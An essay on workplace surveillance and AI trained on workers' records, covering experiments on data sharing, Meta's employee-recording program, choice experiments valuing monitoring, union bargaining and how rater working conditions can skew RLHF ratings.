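An employer that trains AI on records of work gives employees another reason to hold back, because the software may later compete with them. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested whether people respond to this incentive once they know about it. In early 2025, the researchers recruited 1,039 full-time American workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and randomly assigned them to watch one of two animations, each about two minutes long.

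Both videos described AI handling customer chats, expense reports and slide decks, and warned that it might replicate some of the viewer's tasks. Only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of employees at work. The comparison therefore measures the effect of finding out how AI learns these tasks, not of hearing that it might do some of one's work. Afterwards, people who had seen the video with the explanation correctly answered an average of 1.5 out of three questions about training data, compared with 1.0 in the other group.

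| Outcome | Effect of learning that work records can train AI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to share know-how with the employer (five measures combined) | Up 35% | Stated intention |
| Would slow down, do worse work or avoid monitored systems | Up 19%, not statistically significant | Stated intention |
| Would take a pay cut for a ban on monitoring individual work | 10% more likely | Stated intention |
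| Would take a pay cut for a ban on AI that automates core tasks | 3% more likely | Stated intention |
| Lets the researchers train AI on today's survey answers | 3% less willing, marginally significant | Actual permission |
| Price for a 100-minute survey to train AI | $13 higher, not statistically significant | Price asked for paid work |

The table's results about employers are all based on what people said they would do. Only one of the five measures of sharing showed a statistically significant difference on its own. The last two rows are closer to real behavior because everyone in the sample earned money by answering surveys, which AI can increasingly imitate. Cullen and colleagues also reminded some participants that if their price was too high, the researchers might use other people's data. In that group, the fuller video raised the average price by only $4. This suggests that knowing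 the value of one's data doesn't help much when others will sell theirs, though the price estimates are imprecise.

The March 30, 2026 version contains a stronger test, with 971 participants. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, participants could earn a $10 bonus by letting the researchers use survey data they had already provided. Among those who had learned that AI can train on such records, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. The informed group was also less willing to take further surveys at their existing wage.

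These participants gave up money, so the result is much better evidence than a stated intention. But they were taking a survey, where refusing cost them only $10. An employee who refuses her employer may risk her job, so she might agree to share but quietly withhold some things. The result also doesn't show why people refused. Some may have feared losing survey income, while others may have disliked a program imitating them. And the 2025 participants were mostly office workers, 72 percent of whom managed someone. A warehouse picker has fewer ways to hide her methods, though she can still slow down.

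### Who should own the records

Cullen and colleagues also built a model of how workers and a firm would respond to such AI under different rules. Each year, the firm bargains with each worker over what they can produce together. If the worker produces θ and the software could produce α in her position without her, only the difference depends on reaching a deal. Her pay is

γ × (θ − α)

where γ is her share, and she gets nothing if α is larger than θ. Suppose three workers with the same skills each produce 10, and γ is one half. Without AI, each earns 5. In the first year the firm records their methods, and in the second its software can produce 6 in an empty position. Each worker now earns 2, even though the software is worse at the job than she is.

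A worker who foresees this may hide what she knows. If the software copies the best worker it has observed, hiding her methods saves her 3 next year when nobody else has revealed anything, but nothing when a colleague has already revealed the same methods. The same workforce, with the same preferences, could therefore settle into either general secrecy or general openness.

Secrecy can hurt the firm too. In the extreme case, where hiding itself has no downside for workers, they contribute nothing in the first year and the software learns nothing. The firm and every worker end up worse off than if the technology didn't exist. A firm might then gain by promising not to train AI on its workers' records, just as a company might get faster work by promising not to raise a quota.

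The model compares three policies with ownership by the firm. A ban on surveillance prevents the firm from training the software at all. Individual ownership lets each worker sell or withhold her own data. Under collective ownership, the workers bargain together, and if talks fail the firm can use nobody's data. In the example, assuming that the workers have revealed all their methods wherever the firm can record them, their pay in the second year would be:

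| Policy | If the software alone could produce 6 | If it could produce 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance ban | 5 | 5 |
| Firm owns the data | 2 | 0 |
| Each worker owns her data | 2 | 0 |
| Workers own the data collectively | 5 | 6 |

Individual ownership of the data removes the reason to hide, since revealing more can't lower a worker's own pay. But it doesn't protect her when her colleagues sell their data. If she refuses to sell, the firm can train equally good software on the other two workers' data, so hers is worth nothing to it. As in the race for the quota, each worker's choice lowers everyone else's pay. Collective ownership stops the firm from playing the workers off against each other, and lets them share the gain if the software is better than they are.

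Participants still preferred individual ownership. Support for it is about 70 percent in the text of the 2025 draft but 63.8 percent in a chart. In that chart, collective ownership and a ban on using work data for AI each have about 46 percent support. These too are stated preferences, and only people who had seen the fuller video answered. Almost 10 percent said they would give up at least a tenth of their pay for individual ownership, but most would give up nothing for a policy they liked. Participants may have preferred individual ownership because they didn't consider what their colleagues would do, or because they cared about being able to say no for themselves, which isn't in the model.

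The case for collective ownership assumes that workers can agree on how to divide the money, which Cullen and colleagues acknowledge would be hard where some people's data is worth far more than others'. It also assumes that the firm needs its own workers' records. If the firm could buy software that already did the job, workers would gain no bargaining power by withholding their records. Still, collective agreements about data exist. In 2023, the American actors' union won contract terms that stop studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

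AI also weakens the protection workers get from leaving. A picker about to quit needn't worry about next month's quota, but *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how a company's AI can keep using a worker's know-how after she leaves. If a vendor sells the same software to her next employer, what she revealed in her old job could lower her pay in the new one.

### Meta's recording program

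In April 2026, Meta began recording how its American employees used their work computers. Its Model Capability Initiative captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to teach AI agents everyday skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. An internal memo told employees that they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

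Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said this was impossible on a work laptop. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. The same week, it confirmed that it would lay off 10 percent of its workforce, about 8,000 people. Privacy law and worker protections in Europe kept Meta from running the program there.

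Some employees repeatedly ignored the consent prompt, and others disabled the software in their device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*. Employees also handed out flyers and started a petition, which had more than 1,500 signatures by June. They worried about privacy and about training their own replacements, and complained that the software drained their batteries.

Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that they could also ask for a full exemption, but that the memo announcing this gave no criteria. It says the system covered more than 200 applications and websites and might capture emails and chat messages.

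On June 22, a security notice told employees that the program had exposed data in 45,000 internal tables, including private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but it paused the program to investigate. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended but not cancelled. By then the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, but had not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings.

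Two months of protest had won employees only a pause button, but the leak led Meta to suspend the recording almost immediately. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that Meta had accepted the employees' objections.

### Continued use and consent

An employee who kept working on a recorded laptop in May preferred that to quitting, but she may still have hated the recording. Layoffs were under way, so her alternatives were probably getting worse, and openly refusing may have felt dangerous despite what Meta had promised about performance reviews.

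Consent requires more than a preference for staying. On most accounts, a person consents to something only if she understands it and has a reasonable opportunity to refuse. Meta had told employees that they couldn't refuse, so their continued use of the laptops doesn't show consent. Clicking a mandatory prompt shows only that an employee saw it. Employees who kept ignoring the prompt or switched the software off gave much clearer evidence of what they wanted.

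Meta could reply that it owned the laptops, paid for the work and told people about the recording. Many workers accept that kind of argument. In the group that Cullen and colleagues had not told about training data, half agreed that an employer should have the right to what its employees produce, including recordings of how they work, and 14 percent disagreed. But about 11 percent strongly disagreed among people who had learned that such recordings can train AI, compared with 6 percent in the group that had not been told. Some of the acceptance apparently depended on not knowing this.

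The pause button let employees refuse recording only briefly, and covering an eight-hour day would have taken 16 pauses. How people used it is hard to interpret. An employee who never pressed the button may not have minded the recording, may have forgotten about it, or may have worried that frequent pauses would look bad. The petition is also ambiguous. Its 1,800 signatures amount to little more than 2 percent of the roughly 80,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs, but employees who feared for their jobs had a reason not to sign.

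If Meta revives the program and makes it optional, the share of employees who join will be more informative, provided managers can't see who declined. But the recordings would come only from volunteers. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) points out that people who consent to AI training may differ from those who don't, and that knowing about the training may change how people act. In a 2024 experiment by the same researchers, participants rejected more unfair splits of money when they knew their choices would train an AI, even though they lost their own share by rejecting a split. An employee who knows that software will copy her might work more carefully than usual, or leave out the shortcut that makes her hard to replace.

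## Asking workers, and offering them real choices

If Meta made its recording program optional, the share of employees who declined would show how many disliked it, but not how much. Asking them directly has the same weakness. Most people will say they would like less monitoring, because they give up nothing by saying so. Economists get around this by asking people to choose between two hypothetical jobs, one of which pays more but has a feature they may dislike.

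### How a choice experiment works

Suppose a researcher describes two warehouses to a large group of pickers. The first pays $20 an hour and logs idle time. The second keeps no log but is otherwise identical, and the researcher varies its pay at random from one picker to the next. The pickers might choose as follows:

| Pay at the warehouse without the log | Share of pickers who choose it |
|---|---|
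| $20.00 | 90% |
| $19.50 | 70% |
| $19.00 | 50% |
| $18.00 | 25% |
| $17.00 | 10% |

Half the pickers would give up at least $1 an hour to avoid the log, so the median willingness to pay is $1, or 5 percent of wages. A quarter would give up at least $2. The 10 percent who choose the log at equal pay may think it protects them from unfair suspicion, or they may not have read the descriptions.

One choice shows only whether a picker's switching point is above or below the wage they were shown. The researcher finds the full range of switching points by comparing pickers who were shown different wages. Random assignment makes these groups alike on average. Comparisons based on payroll records lack that guarantee, because firms with better conditions often pay more as well.

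Asking workers to choose between described jobs also removes some of what makes staying in a job hard to interpret. A picker comparing two descriptions doesn't have to find either job or risk months without work by moving. Her outside option is the same whichever she chooses, so it doesn't favor either job. But she may still assume things the descriptions don't state, for example that a warehouse without a log has a kinder manager.

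### A choice inside a job application

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, asked applicants for a real job to choose between two work arrangements on the application form. They were hiring telephone interviewers for a national call center and advertised in 68 American metropolitan areas without mentioning the schedule or location. About 7,000 applicants read two job descriptions and typed the number of the one they would choose if both were available. In the main comparisons, one was a 40-hour office job from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, and the other had a different arrangement. The higher wage was $16 or $19 an hour, depending on the city, and the other job's wage was $0 to $5 lower.

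| Alternative to the 9-to-5 office job | Average willingness to pay per hour | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Employer sets the hours a week ahead, including evenings and weekends | $3.41 to avoid it | 20% |
| Option to work from home | $1.33 to gain it | 8% |
| Worker sets her own schedule for 40 hours | $0.48 to gain it | 3% |
| Worker chooses how many hours to work, up to 40 | $0.22 to avoid it (not clearly different from zero) | 1% |

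Applicants differed widely around these averages. About 60 percent put no value on setting their own schedule, but a quarter would have given up at least 10 percent of their wages for it. Almost 40 percent would have refused the job with employer-set hours even if it had paid 25 percent more than the ordinary job.

Cities such as San Francisco and Seattle have passed laws requiring two weeks' notice of shifts, but the 20 percent figure reflects a dislike of evening and weekend work rather than of short notice. The job description had combined the two, so Mas and Pallais tested them separately. Applicants would give up $3.42 to avoid a job with irregular hours that stayed the same every week and were known before starting, almost exactly as much as before. They would give up $3.27 to avoid a regular week that ran from Thursday to Monday. None of the jobs involved being on call or getting less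 than a week's notice, so applicants may still have hated those.

Some people preferred fixed hours to choosing their own, even though anyone who can choose her hours can choose 40. Mas and Pallais asked a separate group of online workers about this. Those who wanted fixed hours typically said they would struggle to make themselves work enough if nobody told them to. The same problem of self-control led typists in India to set themselves targets with a penalty for missing them.

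Many applicants weren't reading carefully. Mas and Pallais estimate that 14.5 percent chose the plainly worse job when it also paid $5 less. In a separate test, 13 percent chose a job whose description ended by saying that it was unavailable. Someone who picks at random gets the worse job only half the time, so more than a quarter of applicants must have been guessing. Let a be half the share who guess, and P the share of attentive applicants who prefer a given job. The share who choose that job is then

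P × (1 − 2a) + a

and the researchers solve this for P. Suppose 20 percent of applicants choose a job with flexible hours that pays $5 less. With a at 0.145, P is (0.20 − 0.145) / 0.71, or 8 percent. Without the correction, the researchers would have thought that a fifth of applicants felt strongly about flexibility, when most of that fifth hadn't read the question. The correction leaves the median alone, because guessing can't move a share that is already at 50 percent.

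Asking before hiring also avoided some of the pressure that people face at work. Applicants had no supervisor to please and no job there to lose, and Mas and Pallais promised not to look at the choices until they had decided whom to hire. Applicants might still have doubted the promise and hidden a wish for flexibility, so the researchers put similar choices to a nationally representative survey panel, whose members had no job at stake. The panel would give up 2.5 percent of wages to set their own schedules, compared with 2.8 percent among applicants. To avoid employer-set hours, the panel would give up 29 percent of wages, more than the applicants would. Among panel members who already worked such hours, a quarter would have given up at least 43 percent of their pay for a 9-to-5 week.

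The choice on the application form didn't remove applicants' need for money. Sixty-one percent of applicants in the main comparisons were unemployed. When Mas and Pallais offered a choice between 20 and 40 hours a week, the median applicant would accept $6 an hour less to work the longer week. A person who takes 40 hours at $10 over 20 hours at $16 earns $400 instead of $320, so she works the extra 20 hours for $80, or $4 an hour. She may do so because she can't live on $320, so her choice doesn't show that she generally values her free time at only $4 an hour.

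The offer was also not binding. The center gave everyone it hired flexible hours, remote work and the highest wage that person had seen, regardless of what they had chosen on the form.

### What people would give up to avoid monitoring

In *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, Lewis (2023) asked about monitoring, which Mas and Pallais did not. The participants were clients of a job center in Holyoke, Massachusetts, a former industrial city with a large immigrant population. Each chose up to nine times between two hypothetical jobs, which they were to imagine as identical to their own job except for pay and five features. Lewis varied these at random.

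In every job, the employer tracked the quality of the work and overall weekly productivity. In some, the employer also used audio, video, GPS and software to follow when, where and how people worked, including their conversations with coworkers. On average, participants treated this extra surveillance as equivalent to a 16 percent pay cut. It outweighed the option to work remotely, which they valued at 13 percent of pay.

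The 16 percent applies to the whole package, and a picker might object far more to a microphone than to a scanner that logs idle time. Participants' valuations also varied widely. If they follow a bell curve, as one of Lewis's models assumes, the model's estimates imply that about one in six participants would not have minded the surveillance or would have preferred it. Participants over 40 would give up 18 percent of wages to avoid it, and younger ones 12 percent.

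Workers whose current job had surveillance minded it less than other workers did. A single survey can't show whether this is because the people who mind most avoid such jobs or because views change with experience. The same uncertainty arises when long-serving pickers seem happier with the pace than new ones.

Lewis's participants were 2,614 volunteers from the almost 85,000 current and former clients the center emailed. They were older than the Massachusetts population and more likely to have a postgraduate degree, but adjusting for such differences made most of the estimates larger. When two jobs differed only in pay, 85 percent of participants picked the better-paid one, so carelessness was less of a problem than it might have been.

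Online gig workers asked for even more, relative to their pay. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* describes experiments on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people do short paid tasks. Mechanical Turk workers required an extra $1.80 an hour to accept monitoring, or 37.5 percent of their average wage, and Prolific workers required $1.60, or 28.6 percent. Telling workers exactly what the employer would collect made them more willing to accept light monitoring but not heavy monitoring. Letting them delete sensitive information didn't significantly reduce their privacy concerns about heavy monitoring. Women were more willing than men to accept monitored work, partly because they expected the records to help them get paid. In Lewis's survey, where monitoring brought no such benefit, women objected to it more than men did.

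The most recent study, Nikolova's *Let Me Check on You* (2026), has a less clear result. Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults how satisfied a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory would be, how meaningful and socially useful the job would seem, and what monthly salary would be fair. Participants then read that the factory was introducing a safety system to spot faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions, in which human supervisors, an AI program or both together would run the system. They then answered the same questions again.

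Compared with human supervisors, the AI program lowered expected job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. Ratings of meaning and social usefulness fell by slightly less. Adding human supervisors to the AI hardly helped. Participants thought the AI systems would protect workers as well as people would, but would respect their privacy and dignity less. In the journal version, Nikolova concludes that the fair-wage answers provide no consistent evidence that participants thought jobs with AI monitoring should pay more, as we might expect them to if the monitoring makes a job worse.

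| Study | What people compared | Whose job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Extensive surveillance or weekly tracking only | Their own, with changes | Would give up 16% of wages to avoid surveillance |
| *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* | Online tasks with or without monitoring | Their own | Would need 29% to 38% more pay to accept monitoring |
| Nikolova | Safety monitoring by AI or by people | A described factory worker's | AI slightly lowered expected satisfaction, with no consistent change in fair pay |

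The Dutch result contradicts the others less than it seems to. In all three versions of the factory, someone or something watched the worker continuously, so the experiment measured the effect of changing who or what does the watching. The monitoring was also for safety. In its 2024 survey of American workers, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth found that monitoring that supports workers, for instance by protecting their health, didn't appear to be related to worse health and well-being, unlike monitoring for discipline. Dong and colleagues note that workers in some earlier studies performed better under AI management because they valued its impartiality, especially when they expected a human manager to be biased. Nikolova described a friendly workplace, which gave participants no reason to expect a biased manager.

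The absence of a wage premium is harder to explain. Participants chose among salary bands €500 wide, which might have hidden small changes, but a 16 percent premium on the roughly €2,840 a month they initially thought fair would be about €450, nearly a whole band. Nikolova's margin of error allows an average increase of only about €15. The premium is probably absent because participants were asked what pay was fair rather than which job they would take. Someone may think an assembly-line worker's salary should depend on skill and effort, and still turn down the factory with the AI for one that paid a little less.

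### Willingness to pay and the need for money

Which group appears to object more to surveillance also depends on whether the objection is measured as a share of wages or in dollars. As a share of wages, the crowdworkers' price for being monitored was about twice that of Lewis's participants. But the percentages imply that the crowdworkers earned only about $5 an hour, while the median wage in Lewis's sample was $26. At that wage, Lewis's figure of 16 percent is more than $4 an hour, and the crowdworkers' price was less than half that. We can't tell from either measure which group suffers more from being watched.

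A worker may be willing to give up only a little pay to avoid monitoring because she dislikes it only mildly or because she badly needs the money. Suppose two pickers each take home $800 a week. One has $780 of weekly bills and would give up 2 percent of her pay to avoid the idle-time log. The other lives with her parents and would give up 10 percent. They may hate the log equally. A company that switched it off only for workers who would accept a large enough pay cut would keep monitoring those who couldn't afford the cut.

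Mas and Pallais found no significant differences by family income in what their survey panel would give up for better schedules. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured shares of wages, so a low-paid worker giving up the same share offers fewer dollars. Family income also isn't the same as spare money, since the picker with $780 of bills could have the same income as someone who is comfortable.

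A researcher can avoid part of the problem by comparing two features for the same person. If the first picker would give up 2 percent of pay to avoid the log and 1 percent to avoid irregular shifts, and the second would give up 10 and 5 percent, both consider the shifts half as bad as the log. A picker's need for money affects both figures in the same way, so it cancels out of the ratio. A union could use these ratios to decide which demand to press first. Finding out which picker minds the log more would still take other evidence, such as whether either has stopped drinking water at work to avoid restroom trips.

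Asking what a picker would pay to escape the log also assumes that the employer is entitled to keep it. If she were entitled to work without it, the question would be how much the employer would have to pay her to accept it. The difference matters because what she can afford limits her answer to the first question but not the second. The crowdwork experiments asked the second kind of question.

All these answers also depend on what people imagine. Someone who has never worked under constant video may misjudge how much it will bother her, and Lewis cautions that views of a union or of remote work may change with experience. An employer could learn more by letting workers spend a month with the log and a month without it, then offering each a real choice between the two at different rates of pay. The employer would have to keep those choices from the workers' supervisors.

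### Letting workers help define the options

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which features to put in the descriptions. A worker whose main complaint was something the researchers hadn't thought of had no way to express it.

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues built a web tool that gives workers some control over how their preferences are inferred, and interviewed 25 workers as they used it. Workers selected the relevant tasks, evaluated them and ranked them. For schedules, they chose the features that mattered to them, then repeatedly picked the better of two schedules. A program used these choices to build a model of each worker's preferences, and the worker judged whether it was right. Suppose a worker selects free weekends and late starts, then chooses a week with a free Saturday and a 6 a.m. start over one with Saturday work and a 10 a.m.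 start. The program infers that weekends matter more to her. If it then predicts that she would start at 4 a.m. to keep Saturday free, she can correct it. No warehouse picker can do this with a model that her employer builds from scanner logs.

Comparing pairs helped some workers discover what they preferred. That is useful to them, but it complicates the idea that choices reveal preferences, because some of them may have had no settled view until they had to choose. Others said their workplaces didn't consistently record or use their preferences. Lee and colleagues also interviewed three managers, who thought the tool could help them satisfy staff but disagreed about what fair scheduling means. Even a perfect model of each worker's preferences wouldn't settle how to divide unpopular shifts, such as those on Christmas Day.

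Workers also have to trust whoever receives the answers. A picker who tells a scheduling program she doesn't mind Sundays may have to work all of them. If she expects this, she will say she minds, for the same reason she might hide her speed from an employer who sets quotas.

Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, gave ride-hailing drivers the broader task of redesigning the platform. The drivers proposed fuller information about how the platform works, bonuses that drivers and the platform would set together, and work recommendations based on drivers' well-being. The drivers considered the interests of platforms and customers as well as their own. A driver who helped set her own bonus target would, like the Indian typists, reveal much more about what she wants than a driver chasing a target that Uber chose for her. But a design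 workshop shows only what drivers can imagine wanting when they don't have to give anything up for it.

The drivers also wanted to pool their data. In *Gig2Gether*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for this and tested it for a week with 16 workers from three platforms. The workers could upload their income and expenses, see trends in their own figures and the group's, and exchange stories. They used it to plan their work and support one another, and imagined using it to test their theories about the platforms' algorithms and to inform policy on pay and safety. Sixteen people can't produce enough records in a week for either purpose, but larger projects have come closer. Hsieh and colleagues cite a calculator that a worker organization and researchers built to audit pay on the delivery app Shipt, and an analysis of Uber and Lyft data that led New York City to adopt a minimum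 pay standard.

Pooled records may help with inferring preferences mainly by correcting workers' beliefs. A driver who suspects that Uber punishes refusals will accept trips she doesn't want. If several hundred drivers compared the offers they received after refusing trips with those they received after accepting, they could find out whether she is right. If they found she was wrong, she could start declining bad trips, and her record would become better evidence of what she likes.

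Some drivers already use software to state their terms in advance. Hsieh and colleagues mention Mystro, an app that automatically declines trips that don't meet limits the driver sets, such as a minimum rate of pay. A limit chosen at home reflects more thought than a decision made in a few seconds while driving. But it can still reflect fear, because a driver who worries about her acceptance rate will set it low.

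### Bargaining, consultation and votes

One picker can't get a camera removed from a shared aisle by accepting lower pay, even if she and all her colleagues would gladly take the pay cut. Decisions like this affect everyone at a site, so workers can only usefully express their preferences about them together. Acting together also means no individual has to be the one who complains.

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 American union members from early 2025. Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, and 42 percent didn't know. The most common provision, which 23 percent reported, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing new tracking tools. Eighteen percent reported a right to an explanation of how the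 employer will use the data, and 12 percent reported a right to correct that data.

A contract shows what a union could win, which may be less than its members wanted. A union might accept a notification clause because the employer refused to discuss limits, or might never raise the subject because members cared more about pay. Bargaining methods also seem to matter. Unions that prepared to strike, or invited members to bargaining sessions, were about 7 percentage points more likely to have such a provision. Hertel-Fernandez notes that these are correlations, and members who attend bargaining sessions may know their contracts better.

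Members with these provisions were more likely to say they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. Across all members, though, 38 percent agreed they had such input and 34 percent disagreed, and "strongly disagree" was the most common single answer. About a quarter of members said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but had no influence over technology at work.

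Lewis's participants didn't expect much help from unions with surveillance either. Non-managers would give up about 4 percent of their wages to have a union. But the sample as a whole valued a union no more in a job with heavy surveillance than in one without. They would have valued it more in the heavily surveilled job if they had expected the union to restrain surveillance.

Consulting workers before a system is introduced may achieve more. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez describes an OECD experiment in which workers at three German manufacturing firms tried a simulated algorithmic management system. The researchers varied its design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works councils, which represent employees inside German firms, then discussed the design and agreed on one that they believed would keep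 the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains. Milanez reports more cautiously that the participants, who came from only three firms, judged that it would. The setting is also unusually favorable, because German law gives works councils a say over technology that monitors employees, so managers have a reason to seek agreement. Aloisi and De Stefano also argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before the employer installs it. Still, letting people try a system before they discuss it addresses a weakness of the choice experiments, in which many participants judged something they had never experienced.

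A serious objection to collective decisions is that they can override minorities. Most of Mas and Pallais's applicants put no value on setting their own schedules. If the applicants had voted on whether to trade that freedom for a 1 percent raise, the raise would have won, although a quarter of them would have given up at least 10 percent of their wages to keep the freedom. Unlike a vote, willingness to pay reflects how strongly people hold a view, but it gives more weight to people with money to spare. Workers also disagree about unions themselves. Managers in Lewis's survey would have given up 3 percent of wages to avoid having a union, even one that would represent them.

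For some working conditions, a contract can protect both groups by guaranteeing each worker a choice, such as between fixed and flexible schedules. This doesn't work for a camera that films everyone or a quota based on the average pace. Some workers have to lose in those cases, and without a vote, the employer usually decides which ones.

Workers may also vote under pressure. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a briefing from an American privacy group, argues that employers use mass data collection and predictions of workers' behavior to discourage organizing, and that AI will make this cheaper. In surveys cited by Hertel-Fernandez, union organizers reported that employers used automated monitoring or management tools against the union in 14 percent of private-sector elections between 1999 and 2003, and 32 percent between 2016 and 2021.

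A secret ballot protects a worker from punishment for her own vote, but not from the consequences of the result. Suppose a union would be worth 4 percent of a year's pay to a warehouse picker, but she believes a union victory would raise the chance that the company closes the warehouse by 10 percentage points. A closure would cost her half a year's pay, so the expected loss is 5 percent of a year's pay, and she votes against a union she would like to have. Concluding from her vote that she doesn't want a union would be the same mistake as concluding from her pace under a quota that she likes working fast. To find out what she wants, a researcher could ask her anonymously how she would vote if the warehouse were certain to stay open.

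## Training AI on the behavior of people with little power

An AI system trained on work records can learn how to do the task, what the employer rewards, or what the worker wants. Developers can easily mistake one for another, because a system that has learned only the first two may still predict workers' behavior very well.

Suppose a ride-hailing platform trains a dispatch program on its drivers' records. The program learns from experienced drivers' routes which airport entrance is quickest at 11 p.m. It also learns, from the trips the platform counts as successes, to favor drivers who accept quickly and rarely cancel. It starts sending one driver most of the late airport trips, with a message saying they match her preferences. When the platform tests the program's predictions, it finds that the program predicted she would accept 95 of the last 100 late airport trips, and she accepted 94.

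The platform then promises not to penalize her for refusing trips for a month, and she believes it. Of the next 100 late airport trips, she accepts 40. She had accepted many of the earlier trips because she thought refusing would bring her worse offers. The program had learned about the airport and the platform's rewards, and the platform can reasonably use both to plan how many drivers it needs. But the message about her preferences was wrong. This mistake would matter more if she later let an AI agent trained on the same records accept trips for her. The agent would keep accepting the kinds of trips she had accepted only out of fear, even on a platform that never penalized refusals.

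### The people who rate AI models

Developers train chatbots partly on the judgments of workers whose employers time and score them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a program estimates a reward that would explain their comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers with a high estimated reward. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that this method usually assumes the same exponential formula that an observer would use to infer a warehouse picker's preferences from their pace.

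Raters usually make the comparisons by applying a client's guidelines rather than saying what they like, though developers often call the results "human preferences". *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, describes raters' feedback as aligning a system with the preferences of clients. One interviewee compares results from two versions of Google's search algorithm and ranks them by how well they meet a user's needs. Applying guidelines is not a problem in itself, since a developer wants raters to mark a false answer as false even if they enjoyed reading it. The ratings become misleading when working conditions keep raters from forming or reporting an honest judgment.

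Researchers had noticed employers' influence on such data before chatbots became popular. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang reported on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for AI developers. They found that clients and managers largely decided how annotators interpreted an image, and that annotators mostly took the imposed categories for granted. Other researchers had mostly blamed biased labels on the annotators' own views. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes the tests and requirements that clients use to identify good data and filter out "bad" workers. Filtering can change the data even if no worker changes her answers. If a client drops raters who often dispute its guidelines, the remaining ratings will agree more with the guidelines.

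### Raters' time, scores and job security

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median job tenure was one year.

| Finding | Share of data workers surveyed |
|---|---|
| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
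| Receive pay for time when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training | 87% |
| Have health insurance from the employer | 23% |
| Believe they are training AI to replace their own jobs | 36% |

Many of these workers value the job's flexible hours and want to stay if pay and conditions improve. Some have illnesses, disabilities or family duties that rule out ordinary workplaces. They may therefore put up with terms that someone with other options would refuse.

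The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. But in a survey that the data company Scale AI commissioned from Oxford Economics (2025), 84 percent of American annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and 94 percent had other professional or academic activities. An annotator with a salaried day job can afford to lose the annotation work, but a degree doesn't guarantee such a job, and 16 percent were looking for one.

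Many raters have an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those in the union's survey felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, told the Guardian that her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 about six months after she started, according to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). In those 15 minutes she had to read, check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more. If a task includes two such responses, reading them takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which leaves 11 minutes to check every claim in both.

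Quality scores can determine whether raters get paid or keep their work. On some crowdwork platforms, workers are paid for a task only if the client approves the result, according to the Dutch research group SOMO. The platform Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, and the Pulitzer Center reports that some Mindrift workers wait weeks or even months without tasks. *Breaking Even April 15* (2026), from Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter that summarizes Reddit posts, relays accounts of people at Outlier who were emailed that they had been "removed for quality reasons" with a score of 4.50. Such posts can't show how common these removals are or whether they were fair.

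Raters may also doubt that the work will last. One GlobalLogic rater estimated that nearly 80 percent of her colleagues on the project had contracts without benefits or paid leave, according to Business Standard (2025). Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could replace the raters. If such a system learns from ratings made in 15 minutes, it may keep repeating the raters' rushed judgments even when no time limit applies.

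### How these conditions could change a model

Scores and time limits could distort ratings in different ways. A score can discourage a rater from reporting what she thinks. Suppose 100 raters compare a short, cautious answer with a long, confident one, and 40 prefer the short answer while 60 prefer the long one. If the employer scores raters by how often they agree with the majority, those who prefer the short answer have a reason to choose the answer they expect most others to choose. If 35 of the 40 switch, 95 raters will choose the long answer.

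A developer who runs the formula backwards would get a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, from the honest ratings, but ln(95/5), or about 2.9, from the scored ratings. The long answer's apparent lead is about seven times as large in the scored ratings, so a chatbot trained on them would be pushed harder toward long, confident answers. The developer may not suspect a problem, since near-unanimous ratings look like high-quality data.

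A time limit can keep the rater from forming a sound judgment. If she can't check a claim, she may rely on how confident it sounds. Her mistakes would then favor fluent answers every time, and collecting more ratings under the same limit wouldn't correct them.

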